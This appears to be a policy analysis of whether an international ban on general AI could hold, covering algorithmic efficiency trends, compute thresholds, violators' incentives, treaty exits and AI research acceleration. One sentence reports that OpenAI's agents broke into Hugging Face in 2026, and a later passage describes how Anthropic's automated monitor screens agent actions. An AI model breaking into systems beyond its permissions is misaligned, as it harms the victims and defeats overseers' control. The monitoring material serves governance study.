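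The shrinking of the window is harder to dismiss than any of the dates. As long as computing power keeps growing and the payoffs and monitoring costs stay fixed, the window in Gan's model eventually falls towards zero, so any agreement of this kind can hold only until some date. Far enough into the pause, the window would halve about once a year. To keep up, the cost of monitoring would also have to halve every year, falling about a thousandfold over a decade. Once the window was shorter than the time needed to restart, even free monitoring wouldn't help.

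If computing power doubled only every 20 years, the window would take about 40 years to halve, and if computing power stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. This supports the argument for limiting chip production as part of a long ban. But the pause Gan describes also stops all work on more capable AI. Under a real ban, any better methods researchers found would shorten the window further.

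## How quickly banned systems become cheaper to build

The time available to respond to a breach of the ban shrinks as general AI gets cheaper to build. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed, and better or more plentiful chips make each operation cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Methods have probably improved faster than that, but nobody knows by how much.

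Governments could restrict chips more easily than the methods for building AI. Only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, and they all need a key machine from one Dutch company, ASML. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares' book website, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain. By contrast, anyone can copy a published method without a factory. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers it difficult to track chips again once they have spread too widely, but almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress. He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.

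### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from a formula for a language model's error, *L*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A better method acts like a larger model or more data, so the researchers multiply *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with time. They then fit those factors to the record of real models.

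*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, but it relies on a 2024 study for this range.

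*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a later estimate. It placed 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of methods from that of compute, it looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within these families, ability rose on average by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute couldn't explain. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

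This figure depends heavily on which Llama family is typical. The three families, each used on its own, give factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which would mean methods aren't improving at all, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that already exists. For each score on an index of benchmarks, the author found the least compute any model had used to reach it, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across score levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×. But results for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, so the author forecast a more cautious 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and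 200×.

A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought two inefficient models were inflating its estimate. When the author removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall about thirteenfold over the following year.

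In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's new personal guess was a rate of about 10 times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and noted a serious objection to the 2024 study, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption could have made the study's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

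The catch-up rate is a poor guide to how soon somebody could build the first general AI. Developers catch up quickly partly through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Under a successful ban, there would be no general AI to distill. The rate of 16 to 60 times a year would apply only to abilities that existing models already have, until somebody broke the ban and built general AI.

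### How soon an ability falls below the monitoring line

The draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and a monitoring line of 10²² FLOP. If an ability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the compute it needs would fall to the monitoring line once methods became 100 times more efficient. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes ln 100 / ln *r* years.

Nobody knows how much compute general AI would need, so the last column gives the wait for a hypothetical system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today.

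| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 1.1 times | 48 years | 121 years |

At any of the published central estimates, the hypothetical system would escape monitoring in little more than a decade. Starting with a much more demanding system adds only a few years. The ban would last for generations only if it slowed research a great deal. If research ran at a tenth of its old speed, as Plan S assumes, a rate of 3x a year would fall to about the rate in the bottom row.

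Governments could keep lowering the limits, as Scher and colleagues expect they would have to, but this would stop working fairly soon. If the computation needed to build a given system fell by a factor of three each year, then after ten years the ceiling would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to prohibit the same abilities. A single H100 running at half speed could perform that many operations in less than ten hours. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips and, after another decade, ordinary consumer computers.

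Slowing research would also achieve less if chips kept improving. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.1 a year while computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5, the cost of training a given system would fall by a factor of 1.65 a year, or a hundredfold in about nine years. The training run would still break the FLOP limit, but many more groups could afford it.

In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander found that restricting chips alone also has limits. An online forecasting tool predicted a technological singularity, or runaway progress, in 2040, and the most drastic restrictions on computing power he could enter moved the predicted date only to 2070.

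These rates could also slow without a ban. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) examined older algorithms for tasks such as sorting and searching. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms and improved 34% of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit or because researchers had already made the easy discoveries. If AI methods followed the same course, a ban that survived its first 20 years might then face less pressure. Nobody has shown where a theoretical limit would lie for training AI.

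### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because it progresses steadily, but also because progress sometimes comes in jumps and a new approach might need far less compute than current ones.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 when it appeared in 2017, equal to about two years' progress at the usual speed. If a ban slowed annual gains to 1.1 times, one such jump would equal about 21 years of progress, and three would bring the compute needed for the hypothetical 10²⁴ system well below the monitoring line. A jump might also come without warning, leaving governments less time to tighten the limits than steady progress would.

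Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if another kind of AI succeeded with far fewer chips. They would extend the research restrictions to any approach that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but someone would first have to recognise that the approach could lead there.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess in *Why a research ban?*, another page of their book's website, that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network.

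If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, losing 99.9% of them would stretch the 4.2 years in the table to more than 4,000. The real slowdown would be much smaller, because large research communities duplicate a lot of work and the people who carried on despite the law would probably be unusually determined. The paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, but they worked at Google, with colleagues and computers that an underground group would lack.

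Enforcement is easier because few people have the right skills. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* puts the number in the hundreds or low thousands, judging by the staff of leading companies, while Scher and colleagues say thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview these people regularly. They could also pay them to work on something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Peter Barnett adds that other governments might notice if top researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

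This advantage could grow or shrink over time. Fewer students would train for a career in a forbidden field, and after 40 years most of the people who built the leading models would have retired. But their methods would remain in published papers that tens of millions of software engineers could read.

### Why restrictions might fail

Peter Barnett expects researchers to be hard to track if they move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that won't open military data centres to inspectors may not open classified research programmes either. A government that had no such programme could then stay under suspicion, as Iraq did before 2003.

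AI systems that could do the research themselves would create a harder problem, because inspectors can't interview every copy of a program. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so it depends on those models being unable to replace skilled researchers. If new software or better ways of using the models made them able to, the scarcity of human experts would no longer protect the ban.

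A ban would slow research more if developing new ideas required large experiments, since the compute limits would prohibit those too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that developers could have developed half of them using no more than eight H100s. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed half. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so an illegal research group could do a lot of useful work on legal hardware.

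*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop progress, because some methods improve models at any scale. It also notes that governments rarely try to monitor research on algorithms, partly because doing so is politically difficult.

However, a count of methods gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend implies a total gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, much of what looks like steady invention comes from using a few old ideas at larger scales.

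That would help a ban last. If training runs stopped growing, much of the measured progress would stop too, and a small hidden project would gain less from the best methods than a large company does today. But the experiments only went up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000 figure comes from extending a trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

The Epoch AI post also suggests that better training data accounts for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Companies would still want good data for permitted tools, and inspectors looking for forbidden algorithms might have no reason to object. A research ban would then miss one of the main reasons costs fall.

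*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that better methods made the most difference to models below the frontier, the kind a hidden project could build. But it also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability, partly because developers kept some methods secret. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a group that started without this knowledge could be almost four years behind. A ban would preserve that obstacle only if the companies' methods stayed secret after their projects closed.

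### Uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment shows that a dangerous technology can get much cheaper without spreading everywhere. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which is too low in natural uranium for a bomb. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium in enormous plants that consumed a great deal of electricity. Gas centrifuges later did the same work with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity used by gaseous diffusion, one of the wartime methods, and in buildings that are easier to hide.

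The improvement helped some states get the bomb. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Yet eight decades after the first nuclear weapon was built, only nine states have them, and some of those began with plutonium instead of enriched uranium. Besides knowing how a centrifuge works, a state needs precisely made parts, uranium and years of practice, while inspectors and exporting countries watch for signs of a programme. Most governments also decided they were better off without the bomb.

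Restrictions on AI research could work in a similar way as long as general AI needed large numbers of specialised chips. Governments might be able to keep those chips scarce even if they failed to keep the method secret. But if AI methods became three times as efficient each year, they would match the fiftyfold saving from centrifuges in less than four years. A finished model is also a file that others can copy, whereas each state that wants enriched uranium has to buy it or run its own plant.

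Yudkowsky and Soares compare illegal AI research to enriching uranium in a garage, but governments, not hobbyists, have got past nuclear controls. The spread of nuclear weapons to nine states counts as limited because deterrence has so far kept those states from destroying each other. Under a ban on general AI, each state that broke the ban would count as a failure.

### What builds up while a ban holds

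Matthew Barnett worried about an overhang of unused chips, but ideas can also accumulate under a ban if scientists in neighbouring fields publish methods that nobody is allowed to try at full scale.

In 2023, a researcher searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for signs of overhang, meaning unusually fast growth after a pause as people took advantage of what had improved in the meantime. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law. The only reasonable match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it never quite returned to its old trend.

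The end of Prohibition in the United States produced no obvious burst of progress. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, although there is too little data on production costs to be sure. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, which would return costs to the level of the 1960s. If progress had continued unseen since then, they could hope for a much larger drop.

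The researcher suggested several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back when it ends. And if the restricted industry was the main customer for some component, the component's makers lose the money they would have spent improving it. AI companies buy most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a strict ban would probably slow chip progress as well. A ban that left a large market for permitted tools would be more like the jet engine case, with other customers paying for the improvements.

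The naval treaties between the world wars show how progress can continue despite a limit. From 1922 the leading naval powers restricted the number and size of their battleships, and for more than a decade they built almost no new ones. But the limits encouraged them to look for other advantages. American designers got better performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, and Italy understated the weight of its ships. Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the main limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

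Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime, and after the United States entered the Second World War it built more than a hundred aircraft carriers, most of them small. One participant in an online discussion of the 2023 search saw this as a clear case of overhang. Another replied that the war was the reason, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The available data on naval tonnage can't settle the matter, because the researcher found that it mixed warships with support vessels and was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

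The treaties are better evidence about substitutes. They limited battleships while engineers improved the aircraft that would make battleships much less important. A limit on training compute could have the same weakness, because today's reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, and that computation doesn't count as training. Peter Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor this use too if it made models dangerous. That would be fairly easy if the dangerous use required a large cluster, since inspectors would already be watching large clusters. But if a few chips were enough, the training limit would no longer prevent the danger it was meant to prevent.

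## How permitted tools raise the reward for breaking a ban

Falling costs let more groups try to build general AI, but a group also needs a reason to try. Whether it has one depends on how much general AI would add to what the group can already do legally and on how likely the attempt is to succeed, and better permitted tools affect both.

### The break-even chance of success

Suppose a government or company that breaks the ban succeeds with probability *s*. Success brings a gain *G*, failure brings a penalty *L*, and the attempt costs *K* either way. Breaking the ban pays on average if

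*sG* − (1 − *s*)*L* − *K* > 0

which means that *s* has to be above (*L* + *K*)/(*G* + *L*). The gain covers only what general AI would add to the permitted tools, since the violator could have those without breaking anything.

If success brings a gain of 100, failure brings a penalty of 20, and trying costs 10 either way (all invented figures), an attempt to break the ban has a positive expected value when its chance of success is above 25%.

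| Change to the example | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Cost falls to 1 | 17.5% |
| Gain doubles to 200 | 14% |
| Gain doubles and cost falls to 1 | 9.5% |
| Penalty doubles to 40 | 36% |
| Gain halves to 50 | 43% |

Falling costs can lower the break-even chance of success only to about 17%, because even a free attempt would bring the penalty if it failed. A growing gain can keep lowering it toward zero. If general AI were worth 1,000 more than the permitted tools, a 3% chance would be enough.

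Permitted tools can also raise a violator's chance of success. In the original example, raising that chance from 15% to 30% would turn an average loss of 12 points into an average gain of 6. But tools might make the penalty heavier too, because a country whose hospitals and factories depended on foreign chips and permitted AI would suffer more if other governments cut it off.

### Tools that speed up AI research

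The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a violator would start with at least the research help that 2026 models can give. The most independent evidence about that help is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff at the AI company Anthropic.

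METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though that estimate is very uncertain.

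On those figures, AI alone would make research about 1.8 times as fast. If it did the same for a secret project, a breakout that would otherwise take 24 months would take about 13. Other states that needed 18 months to detect and stop the project would then be too late.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Someone violating a ban could use the same roadmap.

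The companies also publish their own measures. The figures in the table are all self-reported and come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, and Anthropic's automation index, as described by Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude, its AI model, wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
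| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI agents' success alone on research tasks that take people two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

These measures probably exaggerate how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI warns that part of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026). Staff estimates are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated their own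 speed-up at up to 12 times, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. Some of the researchers said they had developed ideas for the version released in November in conversation with an AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time.

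A violator wouldn't need full automation, though. METR (2026) pointed out in its May review of an Anthropic risk report that AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced the researchers. Running the AI agents might be the harder problem for a hidden project. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. At that rate, a secret team of 100 would use about $88 million worth a year, and it would have to hide either the chips running the agents or its purchases of agent time.

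### When the speed-up feeds itself

A secret project would also have trouble continuing to hire people and buy chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out under what conditions AI progress could keep accelerating without more of either.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect the pace of further discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let *a* be the percentage by which this changes the pace of discovery directly, *b* the percentage by which it raises AI capability, and *c* the percentage by which each 1% of extra capability raises the pace of discovery. Progress then accelerates by itself if

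*a* + *bc* > 1

For progress to speed up, the total has to exceed 1, because efficiency has already grown by 1%. If the pace of discovery grows by less than that, each year's percentage improvement is smaller than the last. With *a* at 0.4, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If better tools raised *c* to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

Cunningham and colleagues then use real data to estimate roughly when progress would accelerate by itself. They find this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual rise at around 9% and think it has been increasing. If they are right, a hidden project with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips would still slow down over time, but a few more years of better permitted tools might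 change that.

Shortages of chips for experiments, good data or people with judgement could keep the total below 1. Isolation could also lower it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that organisations which share improvements can reach self-sustaining acceleration together even when none of them could alone. A lone violator would lose that advantage unless people working on permitted tools kept publishing methods it could use.

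### From adviser to agent

A ban that permits tools and forbids autonomous systems depends on people staying satisfied with tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is the classic argument that they won't. Gwern calls an AI a tool if it only gives answers for people to act on, and an agent if it acts on its own.

His first reason is economic. As a tool gets faster, the person who checks its work becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a program takes ten hours to design a machine part and a person takes one hour to approve the design. Removing the person makes the process 1.1 times as fast. If a better program needs only six minutes, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

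Both changes save exactly one hour, however, so their value depends on how much that hour matters to the user. It matters little to somebody who needs a single part, but a lot to an air force or trading firm that has to act before its rival, or to a company that wants thousands of designs and has few people to approve them. Better tools therefore raise the reward for autonomy mainly where people compete on speed or volume.

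Gwern's second reason is that agents should also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next, so it can learn more from the same resources. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should never do worse than a tool.

He wrote most of this before chatbots became popular, and developers have since gone in the direction he expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares' book website, notes that companies are making AI more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could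 work alone for longer. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. These figures are self-reported too, and the models were improving in other ways at the same time, so greater autonomy can't explain the whole increase.

Some researchers think Gwern overrates agency. They think most of an AI's ability comes from training a very large model to predict existing data, and the agent is a small addition. If so, a permitted tool could be almost as useful as a forbidden agent, which would reduce the gain from breaking the ban. But a violator would also have very little left to build. One contributor to an online debate suggested developing agents sooner, before tools that plan well become so powerful that the first agents to use them are dangerous.

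Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Companies and armed forces

Companies have a lot to gain from going beyond permitted tools. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), as the company prepared to go public and urged an industry-wide pause. Some of that value presumably rests on AI that a ban would forbid, though nobody knows how much. Shareholders who stood to lose it could pay for lobbying, and profits from permitted tools would keep supplying the money.

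Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that secretly kept going might get ahead of everyone who had stopped. This warning is more credible than the same claim from an opponent of a pause, because Anthropic is describing its own industry.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. These answers measure the value of agents the researchers already have. If a ban permitted those agents, their value wouldn't count towards the gain from general AI, and losing them would become part of the penalty for breaking the ban.

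Aguirre argues that governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see general AI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Gwern's example is the American drone programme. The Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and there were signs that busy operators were starting to approve decisions without properly checking them. American officials had insisted that they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit afterwards.

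An autonomous drone isn't general AI, and a ban might well permit it. The example shows that armed forces may drop human approval when it slows them down, but it doesn't show that they would break a treaty. Demand for general AI would more likely come from work such as planning campaigns or designing weapons, where each side's permitted tools could make the other side's human planners look slow.

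### If tools satisfy the demand

Aguirre expects the opposite effect. He thinks tools could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from general AI. On this view, every improvement in permitted tools leaves less to gain from breaking the ban.

The two effects can occur together. Suppose general AI is worth 150 and permitted tools already provide 50, so the extra gain is 100. If the tools improve until they provide 120 and general AI is still worth 150, the gain falls to 30 and the break-even chance of success rises from 25% to 60%. But better tools might also make general AI more valuable by filling the economy with robots and software that it could run. If its value rose to 320 while the tools still provided 120, the gain would be 200 and the break-even chance would fall to 14%.

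Meeting demand with permitted tools seems more likely to restrain voters than companies. A patient with a cure has no reason to care whether a tool or an agent found it. But by Aguirre's own account, companies want to stop paying for human labour, and a tool that needs a person to direct it can't eliminate all of that expense. Companies might still accept tools if they were profitable enough, since a business with large legal profits has more to lose from sanctions.

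The extra gain could also be small because AI improvement levels off. An essay in Persuasion, written against a ban on superintelligence, argues that almost every real process of improvement eventually stops. If so, a violator might spend a great deal to build something only slightly better than the permitted tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also allows that research could become difficult enough to end a period of acceleration. METR, however, saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though with little confidence.

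The same essay also says that advanced AI could help against new viruses, asteroids and famine, and that restricting it might block tools people need to survive. A government facing one of these disasters could decide that the permitted tools weren't good enough. The gain from breaking the ban to build general AI could then jump within weeks, even if people had been satisfied with the permitted tools until then.

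### If the gain is negative

General AI might be worth nothing to the party that builds it. Aguirre argues that it would absorb power instead of granting it, so a government that won the race would end up with less control than before. If *G* is zero or negative, or positive but smaller than the cost, *K*, no chance of success makes breaking the ban worthwhile.

Suppose a violator values building a general AI at 100 if it keeps control of the AI and at −400 if it doesn't. It would expect to break even if it saw a 20% chance of losing control. If permitted tools raised the value of a controlled general AI to 300, the break-even chance would rise to about 43%. A government that put the risk at 30% would then have a reason to break the ban that it lacked before the tools improved. So fear of catastrophe can protect a ban against a rising reward only if the fear grows too.

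The incidents of summer 2026 may have had that effect inside OpenAI. Its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, growing faster after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. If permitted tools instead worked safely for decades, people might conclude that general AI would be safe too.

### Whether tools help inspectors more than violators

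Aguirre also expects AI tools to help people govern powerful AI. Anthropic already uses software to watch its agents, about 30,000 of which are running at any time. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. The system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person.

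Inspectors could use similar software to look for forbidden research in permitted data centres. Hidden data centres would be harder to inspect, because a violator would keep its records secret, whereas Anthropic can read everything its agents do. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute raises another danger, that faster research could outrun the inspectors' ability to measure what a system can do.

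Suppose tools cut the breakout time from 24 months to 12 and detection time from six months to two. If sanctions and chip embargoes still took 12 months to work, enforcers would need 14 months in total, and the violator would succeed. Tools would speed up only part of the enforcers' work. Software can search records overnight, but ministers still have to agree on a response, and an embargo works only once the violator starts running short of chips. Tools favour the enforcers if detection takes most of the time, or if governments have agreed on their response in advance.

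### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers could test the satisfied-demand argument by surveying people about what they would trade for the next, more autonomous version of their agents, where OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep their present ones. If the amount they would trade shrank with each generation while the tools improved, demand would be approaching its limit. What companies are willing to pay for autonomy would be better evidence than a survey, especially in businesses that compete on speed.

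Researchers could measure how much the permitted tools help a violator by repeating Owen and Bye's experiment with small teams of people. Every team would get only as many chips as a hidden project might have, and some would also get the tools. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would show whether the 9% return is approaching 15%. Governments would have to collect them before a ban began, because companies would stop the research that produces them once the ban took effect.

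Inspectors could measure their progress by having a separate team hide mock projects, then timing their searches with and without AI tools. The tools would be making a ban safer if the total time for detection and response fell faster than the breakout time.

Expectations of catastrophe are the hardest to measure, because a government that planned to cheat could claim to have the same fears as one that didn't. Actions aren't always better evidence. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in September 2026, while the company's research was accelerating. He may have been sincere and still unwilling to stop alone, so the company's behaviour doesn't show whether it would build general AI if it could do so in secret while everyone else kept to a ban.

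## What happens to treaties when governments change

A government that keeps a ban because it fears general AI could lose power to one that doesn't share that fear. The new government might be able to leave without breaking the treaty, because most arms treaties let a member withdraw after a few months' notice. States have left several important agreements this way since 2001, and their reasons give some idea of how much a change of government matters compared with other causes.

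### How a state leaves a treaty

| Agreement | Purpose | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Reserves Antarctica for peaceful use | At least four years, by a route nobody has used |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Limits the spread of nuclear weapons | Three months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles | Six months |
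| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans biological weapons | Three months |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Six months |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans chemical weapons | 90 days |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Bans antipersonnel landmines | Six months, or until the end of any war the state is fighting |
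| New START (2010) | Capped deployed American and Russian nuclear weapons | Three months |

Most of these treaties have a "supreme interests" clause. A government that wants to leave has to explain why by declaring that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. But it decides for itself whether that is true, so no one else can veto its withdrawal.

A notice period helps the other members of a ban only while general AI takes a long time to build. Suppose they need 12 months to stop a state that has announced its departure. If the state waits out a six-month notice period before starting work, they succeed as long as building general AI takes more than six months. With three months' notice, it has to take more than nine. The departing state could also spend the notice period hiring researchers and buying chips for permitted tools.

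Leaving out an exit clause doesn't reliably keep members in a treaty. Under international law, the presumption is that a state can't leave a treaty that has no such clause, but Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union had earlier left the World Health Organization. Both returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as if they had only been absent. A state that left an AI ban for a few years might build general AI before it rejoined.

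International law also doesn't settle who within a country can decide to leave a treaty, as the law-school note *Treaty Exit* explains. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) finds that the executive usually decides alone. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but the constitution doesn't mention leaving one. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and the Supreme Court declined to rule. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presidents have since ended dozens of treaties by themselves, usually without controversy. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies treaty, but the Trump administration gave notice the following May without waiting the 120 days.

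If a president withdrew from an AI treaty but Congress had also passed a ban like the one Sanders proposed, companies in the United States would still have to obey the ban until Congress changed the law. However, foreign inspectors might have to leave, and other governments would then have to trust American officials to enforce the ban. Rejoining the treaty could also be harder than leaving it, since lawyers disagree about whether a later president would need a new Senate vote.

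### The main exits since 2001

| Exit | Took effect | Followed a change of party? | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | June 2002 | Yes | New missile threats, better defences |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | January 2003 | No | American threats |
| United States, Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | Yes | Terms too weak |
| United States, INF Treaty | August 2019 | Yes | Russian cheating, Chinese missiles |
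| United States, Open Skies | November 2020 | Yes | Russian cheating |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | March 2025 | No | Threat from Russia |
| Five European states, landmines | December 2025 to February 2026 | No | Threat from Russia |
| New START expires | February 2026 | Yes, though it had a fixed term | Russian violations, China's absence |

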